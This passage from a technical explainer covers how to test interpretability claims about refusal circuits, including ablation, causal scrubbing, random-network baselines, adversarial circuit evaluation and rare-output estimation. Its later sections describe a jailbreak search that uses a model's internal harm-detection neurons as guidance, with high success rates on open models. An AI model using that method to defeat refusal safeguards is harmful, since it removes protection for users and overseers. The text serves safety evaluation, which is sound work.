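Some of this variation reflects real differences in what each ablation removes. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carries only token positions. Setting it to zero destroys that information and breaks the model, but replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of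 the task.

The same issue could lead to a serious mistake about refusal. If an engineer ablates a harm-detecting head by replacing its output with its average over harmful prompts, the average still carries the signal that the prompt is harmful, so the head will look unimportant. The replacement value has to come from harmless prompts or a mixture. Wang and colleagues similarly averaged over sentences with three different names, so that the average would not reveal that a name was repeated.

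Miller and colleagues recommend that engineers match the test to the claim, ablating connections if the record lists connections and ablating by position if it specifies token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that testing whole components can inflate a circuit's score, because the components can use connections that the record does not list. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling replacement values rather than using zeros or averages, which can put the model into states that it never normally enters. No single method suits every claim, so a record should report results from more than one and describe each method exactly.

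### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore turns the criteria into statistical tests. Each test's null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and the circuit being tested passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis |
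|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts (40–60%) |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Removing a connection from the circuit usually matters more than removing a randomly added one |

For the minimality test, "usually" means at least 90% of the time. The researchers tested two circuits in compiled transformers and four that people had found in trained transformers.

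| Task | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the proportion of x's | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Two-layer | Pass not achieved | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | Four-layer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
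| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be useful. One that always scored 1% below the model would fail because it would never outscore the model. Passing can also be weak evidence of equivalence if the sample is small. A circuit that outscored the model on 8 of 10 prompts would pass at the usual 5% significance level, but one that did so on 80 of 100 would fail. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

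The researchers also ran easier tests against random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its score is clearly not due to chance. But they could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, without reducing faithfulness, so the boundaries of both circuits are imprecise.

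### Testing what the components do

A record can list the right components and still describe them incorrectly. Causal abstraction is a theory for checking such descriptions. Researchers write the description as a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and test whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one location in the network holds the sum of the first two. An interchange intervention would test this by running the network on (4, 5, 6), saving the activity at that location and inserting it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use the location, and an output of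 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers.

One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls the share of correct predictions interchange intervention accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that does its task perfectly but scores poorly. When this happens, the algorithm may be wrong, or the researchers may have matched one of its variables to the wrong place in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that even with a high score, a very complicated match between network and algorithm may give little insight, and several explanations may fit equally well.

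Suppose a record of a refusal circuit describes an attention head as signalling that a request is harmful. Inserting the head's output from a request about bombs into a request about cakes should make the model more likely to refuse. Swapping its output between requests about bombs and poisons should change nothing. If the second swap does change the reply, the head probably also carries information about the topic.

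Causal scrubbing applies swaps of this second kind throughout the network at once. Redwood Research's example is a network that takes three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It replaces B's activity in the same way, using a different input, and replaces all supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

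Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The model kept 84–88% of its performance when they tested a hypothesis about which heads matter, with a partial account of how they work. It kept only 72% under a fuller account, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. On a second task, continuing repeated patterns, testing a simple textbook explanation preserved 35% of performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding routes the explanation had left out.

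A wrong description can also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. It can also miss components that suppress the behaviour, since removing them may improve the score and hide other losses.

Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that it makes explanations look bad because they really are unimpressive, and that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Shlegeris now favours judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several small models. A practical result such as catching more jailbreaks would be valuable in a safety record, but it wouldn't show that engineers can safely rely on the description when they edit the model.

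Engineers can also test a description by using it to predict behaviour on new inputs. Since the indirect-object circuit works by detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected more errors when both names appear twice. They added a sentence that repeated "Mary", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

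### A minimum set of tests

No single test catches every kind of error, so a record of a safety-critical circuit should include at least these:

| Test | What to report | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone on new prompts | Average and spread of faithfulness, with resampled and average values | The circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour |
| Run random circuits of the same size | Their faithfulness | Any circuit of that size would do as well |
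| Ablate the circuit | Share of the behaviour that remains | Other routes produce the behaviour |
| Remove the main components, then test the rest | Components whose effect grows, and the largest gap between circuit and model | Missing backups |
| Remove each listed component, with and without its backups | Change in score | Unnecessary components |
| Swap activity between prompts | Share of correct predictions, including predictions of no change | Wrong descriptions |

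*MechRL* uses similar random-circuit and ablation checks, and also compares its results with circuits that people found earlier. That comparison is rarely possible for refusal, because refusal has no agreed reference circuit. Causal scrubbing is worth adding when a record describes most of a circuit's connections, because it can test only the descriptions in the record.

The new prompts should include different wordings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes one indirect-object circuit that was found on sentences with two people. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Prompts for testing a refusal circuit should also include harmless requests, which Yu and colleagues' test lacked.

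Engineers also have to decide what faithfulness score is high enough. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of 85%. That rule is reasonable for research, but it doesn't mean that the circuit and the model agree on 85% of requests. If the model's output only narrowly favors refusal, a small error in the circuit's output can reverse the decision. A safety record should also state how often the circuit and the model make the same decision, separately for harmful and harmless requests, and list the prompts on which they differ most.

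## Checking that the match is not an accident

A refusal circuit can match its model's behavior on every test prompt and still be the wrong explanation. The search method may find circuits in any network, even an untrained one. Several circuits may fit equally well. The test may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or the circuit may depend on which prompts the researchers chose.

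### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons on noise give about 50 false positives.

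*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It lists studies in which probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activity), sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks with the same architecture and calculate

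p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If 2 of 100 random networks do, p is 3/101, or about 0.03.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of the information is already present in the vectors for individual words, and it survives a pass through random layers.

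Some findings pass this check. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. When researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its word vectors, probes on the last layer still explained about 38% of the variation in the coordinates. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better, so training had added some geographical structure.

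Shi and colleagues used random circuits from the same model, which test whether the choice of components matters. A random network tests whether training matters, but it is too easy a comparison for refusal because it never refuses anything. Engineers could instead use a checkpoint from before safety training, or shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels and repeat the search. If the search finds equally convincing harm-detecting heads with shuffled labels, the original heads are poor evidence. Shuffling the labels doesn't require retraining the model.

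### Several circuits that fit equally well

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it both from circuits to explanations and from explanations to places in the network.

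| Search | Perfect matches |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Ways to read each circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in total |
| Places where either of two candidate algorithms fits | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although they compute XOR through different intermediate steps.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models because they do many tasks. XOR also has only four input combinations, so it rules out far fewer explanations than a language task would. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten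 zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Whether that is enough depends on how engineers use the record. For predicting refusals on familiar requests, any of the matching circuits may be enough. Relying on any one of them is riskier for jailbreaks, because explanations whose predictions match on every tested prompt can differ on new ones. An engineer who edits the model using one circuit may also leave another working.

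Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always identify a single circuit, because two interchangeable components can give two faithful circuits of the same size. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If A is set to 1 when X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0 because it doesn't include A. Only the circuit with both components matches the model under every such intervention.

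In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. A practical approach is to run the search several times, record every circuit that fits, and test the model on prompts where those circuits produce different outputs. Yu and colleagues' partly overlapping refusal circuits for Llama would be a good place to start.

### Effects that the test creates

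Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activity instead of all of it. If v is the direction, with length 1, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of activity along it in runs A and B, the patched activity in run B is

h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, trains v so that the patch changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

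| Hidden value | Weight on output | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1, patched from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| h₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The real signal travels through h₃. The last column shows a patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the patch spreads that difference to h₂, which is zero in every normal run. The output becomes 5, as if the direction carried the input, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

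Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched separately in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name.

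| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of the activity | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the name mover heads. Removing this part from the MLP direction mostly eliminates the effect, and patching all of the MLP's activity makes the model slightly *more* confident in the right name. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

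Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed with this interpretation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* shows that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail. In the toy network, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of that direction lies in a combination of h₂ and h₃ that cancels out at the output, and patching without that part gives an output of only 1.8. They also note that the MLP patch in GPT-2 changed just 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one signal.

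Wu and colleagues' first objection is a good reason not to rely on that check alone, but the objection doesn't explain why a direction in the MLP should have a large effect when the whole MLP has almost none. Comparing a direction with the whole component is therefore a useful second check. The misleading direction in the toy network would still pass it, because patching all three hidden values also gives 5.

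*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching part of a model's state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction learned with DAS moved the model's judgement of film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire final state. The rest of that state must therefore move the judgement in the opposite direction, by about twice the effect of replacing the entire state.

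The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it favours directions that leave out this opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept. Even the good residual stream direction in GPT-2 has a small excess, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. A record that includes a learned refusal direction should also report the effect of patching the whole state.

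### Descriptions flexible enough to fit any network

Causal abstraction has a similar problem. It requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and researchers choose how complicated that map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the map has no limits. In its experiments, flexible maps reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights.

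One of the conditions is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from that activity and do the algorithm's computation itself. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to a random network. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Testing on new prompts doesn't reliably expose the problem, because the learned maps also worked on data held back from training.

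Researchers can also allow only linear maps, which can do less of the algorithm's computation themselves. This makes sense if the network stores the relevant variables as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store information this way. So linear maps are a reasonable default for language models, but a poor linear match doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent. A good linear match can also mislead, because DAS uses linear maps and can still give misleading results.

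### Circuits that depend on the sample of prompts

Chu and colleagues checked the stability of their refusal components by repeating the search on five random samples of their prompts. *Certified Circuits* turns this idea into a guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability d, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
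3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of runs, by a statistical test, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. If neither holds, label it unstable and leave it out as well.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a component then stay the same after any r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d, rounded down

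For image classifiers, the researchers used τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one changed image out of 50. For one GPT-2 task they used d = 0.99, which extends the guarantee to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts, but each run of the search then uses only one prompt on average. The guarantee also applies only to the voting procedure, so a single ordinary search on the same data could still give a different circuit.

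The voting can remove components that respond to irrelevant cues. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the unstable neurons responded to hands and wrists. The certified circuits also did well on unusual images. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-101, an image classifier, using circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
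|---|---|---|---|
| The same ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. A circuit with 94% accuracy where the full model has 7% does not describe what the model does. The gains also depended on the architecture. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, certified circuits improved on ordinary ones by at most about 2 percentage points.

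For a refusal circuit, the certificate would show that the list of components doesn't depend on a few particular prompts, but it would not detect a bias that all the prompts share. If every harmful prompt began with "How do I", a head that responds to those words could be selected in every vote. Engineers still need prompts from other sources.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can run a method on a random network to check that it doesn't find a mechanism where there is none. They also need positive controls, which are networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, makes such networks. A researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and Tracr converts the program directly into weights.

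Methods can do very well on simple networks like these. Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC fully recovered a toy model's circuit, and in Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, circuits from compiled transformers did better than those from trained ones. But Miller and colleagues found that even with a compiled network, the result can depend on the ablation method.

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable normally has its own place in the residual stream, so there is little superposition. InterpBench, a collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is more realistic because its networks learn their weights through ordinary training, though with extra objectives. One objective trains a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and another penalises any effect that components outside the intended circuit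 have on the output. One of the networks performs the name task with a known circuit.

That second objective also limits what InterpBench can show, because it discourages the backups and parallel routes that make circuits in ordinary models hard to identify. A method that succeeds on these networks may therefore still miss half of a refusal mechanism in an ordinary model, though one that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. A harder control would test whether the method finds both routes in a network that has two separate routes to the same refusal.

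## Searching for inputs on which the circuit fails

Miller and colleagues found that average scores can hide large mismatches between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. To look for them systematically, researchers rank prompts by how far the circuit's output is from the model's and study those with the largest differences.

### The worst cases of three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the first systematic test of this kind. They examined the indirect-object circuit and two others that Shi and colleagues also tested, one that chooses a later year and one that names variables in Python documentation. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 prompts to run it on and 1,000 more to supply replacement activity for everything outside it. They tried all one million pairs and, for each pair, measured the KL divergence between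 the intact model's output and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If a model gave its next word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean about one in 2 million. Even the means are high, but this test is harder than the usual one. In the original data, the replacement prompt differed only in its names. Here it could also mention a different place and object, so the activity outside the circuit was more misleading.

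Many of the indirect-object circuit's worst failures involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight objects in equal proportions, so the romantic ones weren't rare, but an average over all prompts would still not reveal the problem.

In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the prompt it was completing. Components outside the circuit must therefore carry information about parameter names.

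The later-year circuit's worst cases are less worrying. After a year ending in 94, only the five endings from 95 to 99 are valid. The replacement prompts all used years ending in 01, after which 98 endings are valid. If the model spread its probability evenly over all valid endings and the circuit followed the replacement prompt completely, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0, because the prompts allow such different numbers of answers. In the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was still the same as the model's.

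### When the format of the prompt changes

The prompts in that study all followed the format of the original tasks. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the format in a way that should make the indirect-object circuit fail. Like Wang and colleagues, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", and in a second version they added two such sentences. The circuit is described as discarding repeated names, so no name should have been left.

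| Times "Mary" appears | Model's score | Circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

With "Mary" repeated once, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, so the circuit's description is incomplete. The circuit run alone did even better than the full model, which the researchers traced to their test method. To run the circuit alone, they ablated the routes by which most words reach the heads that detect repetition. Only the second "John" still had a route, so those heads always marked John as the name to suppress, even though "Mary" was also repeated.

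Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. The new circuits used exactly the same heads as the original, with some extra connections, and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. The original list of heads therefore applied to the changed prompts better than the description of what those heads do.

Other circuits change more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence format, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. One circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt, but patching it on another prompt promoted singular verbs. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people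 can phrase a task in countless ways.

The effect of format also depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for the name task divide mainly by the order of the names, while Gemma's do not divide so simply. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that rate text and found that the circuits before and after the instructions were reworded always shared more than 45% of their components, although specific connections changed.

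Two circuits that look different may still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found with words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, and its tests detected that the two rules used different components.

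This result doesn't contradict Wu, Tonin and Cevher's, because the study varied how common the words were but not the format. It suggests that engineers who find different circuits for plain and coded requests should test each circuit on the other kind of request before listing two mechanisms in a refusal record. In these tests, they should keep only the connections listed in the record, since keeping every outgoing connection of the listed components raised accuracy in the copying study by up to 85 percentage points.

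### How much a sample can rule out

The maximum divergences above are only the worst results among the prompts that the researchers happened to draw. To say something about prompts they didn't draw, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a bound on percentiles. Draw n independent inputs, sort their divergences from smallest to largest, and take the value at rank

k = (p + ε)n, rounded up

where p is the percentile to bound, written as a fraction, and ε is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

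P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

To bound the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence, 1,049 samples are enough. The bound is the value at rank 1,044, which is the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. On average, about ten of the 1,049 values exceed the true 99th percentile. The sixth-largest falls below it only if five or fewer values exceed it, which happens about 5% of the time. A simpler approximation to the confidence, 1 − exp(−2nε²), would require 59,915 samples, so the exact calculation is worth doing.

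The bound requires independent samples, but the million pairs in the experiment reuse the same prompts. The researchers therefore treat them as only 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. The bound also does not cover the worst 1% of inputs. If ten million requests came from the same distribution, the circuit could differ from the model by any amount on 100,000 of them.

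For pass-or-fail results, such as whether the circuit and the model both refuse, the sampling formula given earlier is enough. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, ten million requests could still include about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure per ten million requests would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

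Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p, often tiny but not zero, that a model's reply to each test prompt would show an unwanted behaviour. They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor.

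Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 with p = 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompts would succeed about 5% and 13% of the time. In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt.

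These figures all describe random draws, so none of them holds against someone who chooses the inputs. An attacker can search for a rare failure, reuse it and share it. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with 64 known jailbreak texts and gave all 6,400 combinations to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but none worked. If these had been independent random trials, they would have put an upper bound of about one in 2,000 on the failure rate. A guided search then found a working jailbreak for 96 of the 100 requests.

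### Using internal activity to guide the search

That search was for safety failures, so it didn't need a circuit record. Most automated searches of this kind grade the model's replies. When a model refuses nearly everything, the grades give little guidance, because a prompt that almost succeeded gets the same grade as one that came nowhere close.

Xu and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and combined them into an alarm score between 0 and 1 that they could calculate before the model wrote anything. Their program varied the text around each request, but not the request itself, and favoured variants with lower scores. It found jailbreaks for every request on three of five open models, and for 96% and 76% of requests on the other two. On GPT-OSS-20B, with changes made at random places in the text, the search succeeded on 21% of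 requests when it used the alarm score and on 4% when it used grades of the model's replies.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a search guided by neurons chosen only from plain requests found jailbreaks for 74% of requests. Choosing the neurons from requests inside jailbreak texts as well raised this to 100%. A refusal-circuit record based only on plain requests may therefore list components that are less informative about what happens during a jailbreak.

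If a search like this finds nothing, the model may still be unsafe. On GPT-OSS-20B, extending the search from 20 rounds to 100 raised its success rate from 96% to 99%, so the shorter search had missed jailbreaks for some requests. The search also favours jailbreaks that make the model less likely to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, so a jailbreak that blocks only the refusal could leave the alarm score high, and the search could miss it.

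Internal scores also don't always match behaviour. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared related models by how closely their activity on harmful requests matched a refusal direction. A calibrated version of this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with refusals across 18 models. But one modified Gemma model complied with fewer harmful requests than the official release (7.6% against 23.0%), even though its activity matched the direction less closely. So engineers still need to check what the model writes.

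### Changing the activity directly

Instead of searching for input text, engineers can also search the model's internal activity for a small change to the residual stream that makes the model produce a forbidden output. As Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, latent adversarial training uses such changes as training cases. It can help even when nobody can find a text that triggers the behaviour.

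A successful change shows that the model would misbehave in that internal state, but perhaps no text can produce that state. The misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues studied worked through unnatural states of this kind. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed a harmful change within the permitted size, and a real prompt may move the activity further than that size allows.

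### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction, where the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use computation equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model. The researchers used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities.

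Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target output and then weights the results to correct for the search. Suppose an output has a probability of one in ten million on ordinary inputs. If the researchers sample a particular set of triggering inputs 100,000 times as often as usual, each success from that set counts as 1/100,000 of a success. With the right corrections, the average is an unbiased estimate of the original probability.

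*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a related method by Angell and colleagues, who steer a model so that harmful replies become common, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply to a particular prompt.

Importance sampling fails when the search finds no triggering input, because it then estimates the output's probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu found that this often happened for the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's test, even though all of those outputs had probabilities above zero. An estimate of zero from this method therefore doesn't prove that the output is impossible.

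Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a triggering input. It splits the model's final activity on each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling overall, but they argue that this approach could work where searching is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output from the cryptographic function SHA-256, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

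The two parts may not really be independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. They propose a different search through the model's final activity:

1. Draw many examples from a distribution fitted to the model's real activity, and score each by how close the target token is to being the top choice.
2. Discard the lowest-scoring examples and replace them with copies of the others.
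3. Vary the copies at random, keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution and above the current score.
4. Repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If a tenth of the examples survive each of seven rounds, the estimate is one in ten million. In tests on the same small models, these estimates were centred closer to the true values than the older method's, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong shape at its extremes. For a safety decision, the older method's tendency to overestimate may be preferable, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

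All these tests covered a single token, but a harmful reply is usually many tokens long. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's yes-or-no verdict on the whole reply instead, although they did not test this.

A more recent paper from the center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), calculates how the mean, spread and higher-order statistics of a network's activity change from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with that much computation would usually find no examples. However, the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, and the researchers describe trained networks as a key remaining challenge.

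### What to do with a failure

When a search finds a failure, the engineer should run the intact model on the same input and classify the result.

| What the engineer finds | Classification | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks the specification, as the record predicted | Safety failure | The model |
| The model obeys the specification, but not as the record predicted | Description error | The record |
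| The model breaks the specification, and the record predicted otherwise | Both | The model and the record |
| The mismatch appears only under one ablation method or one way of scoring | Measurement error | The test |

A measurement error can look like a serious circuit failure. On one prompt, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the gap between circuit and model was about 80 times the model's own effect. Ratios this large usually occur because the model's effect is close to zero, as with the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found, so an engineer should also look at the absolute difference. Nainani and colleagues' result is a good reason to also check which routes the ablation removed.

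For a description error, the next step is to find the missing component. The engineer can run the circuit on the failing prompt and restore the components outside it to their normal activity, one group at a time in case some work only together. If restoring a group makes the circuit's output match the full model's, that group contains a candidate. To test the romantic-object hypothesis, for example, the engineer could compare sentences that differ only in whether John gives a necklace or a book, and look for components whose restoration changes the output only for the necklace.

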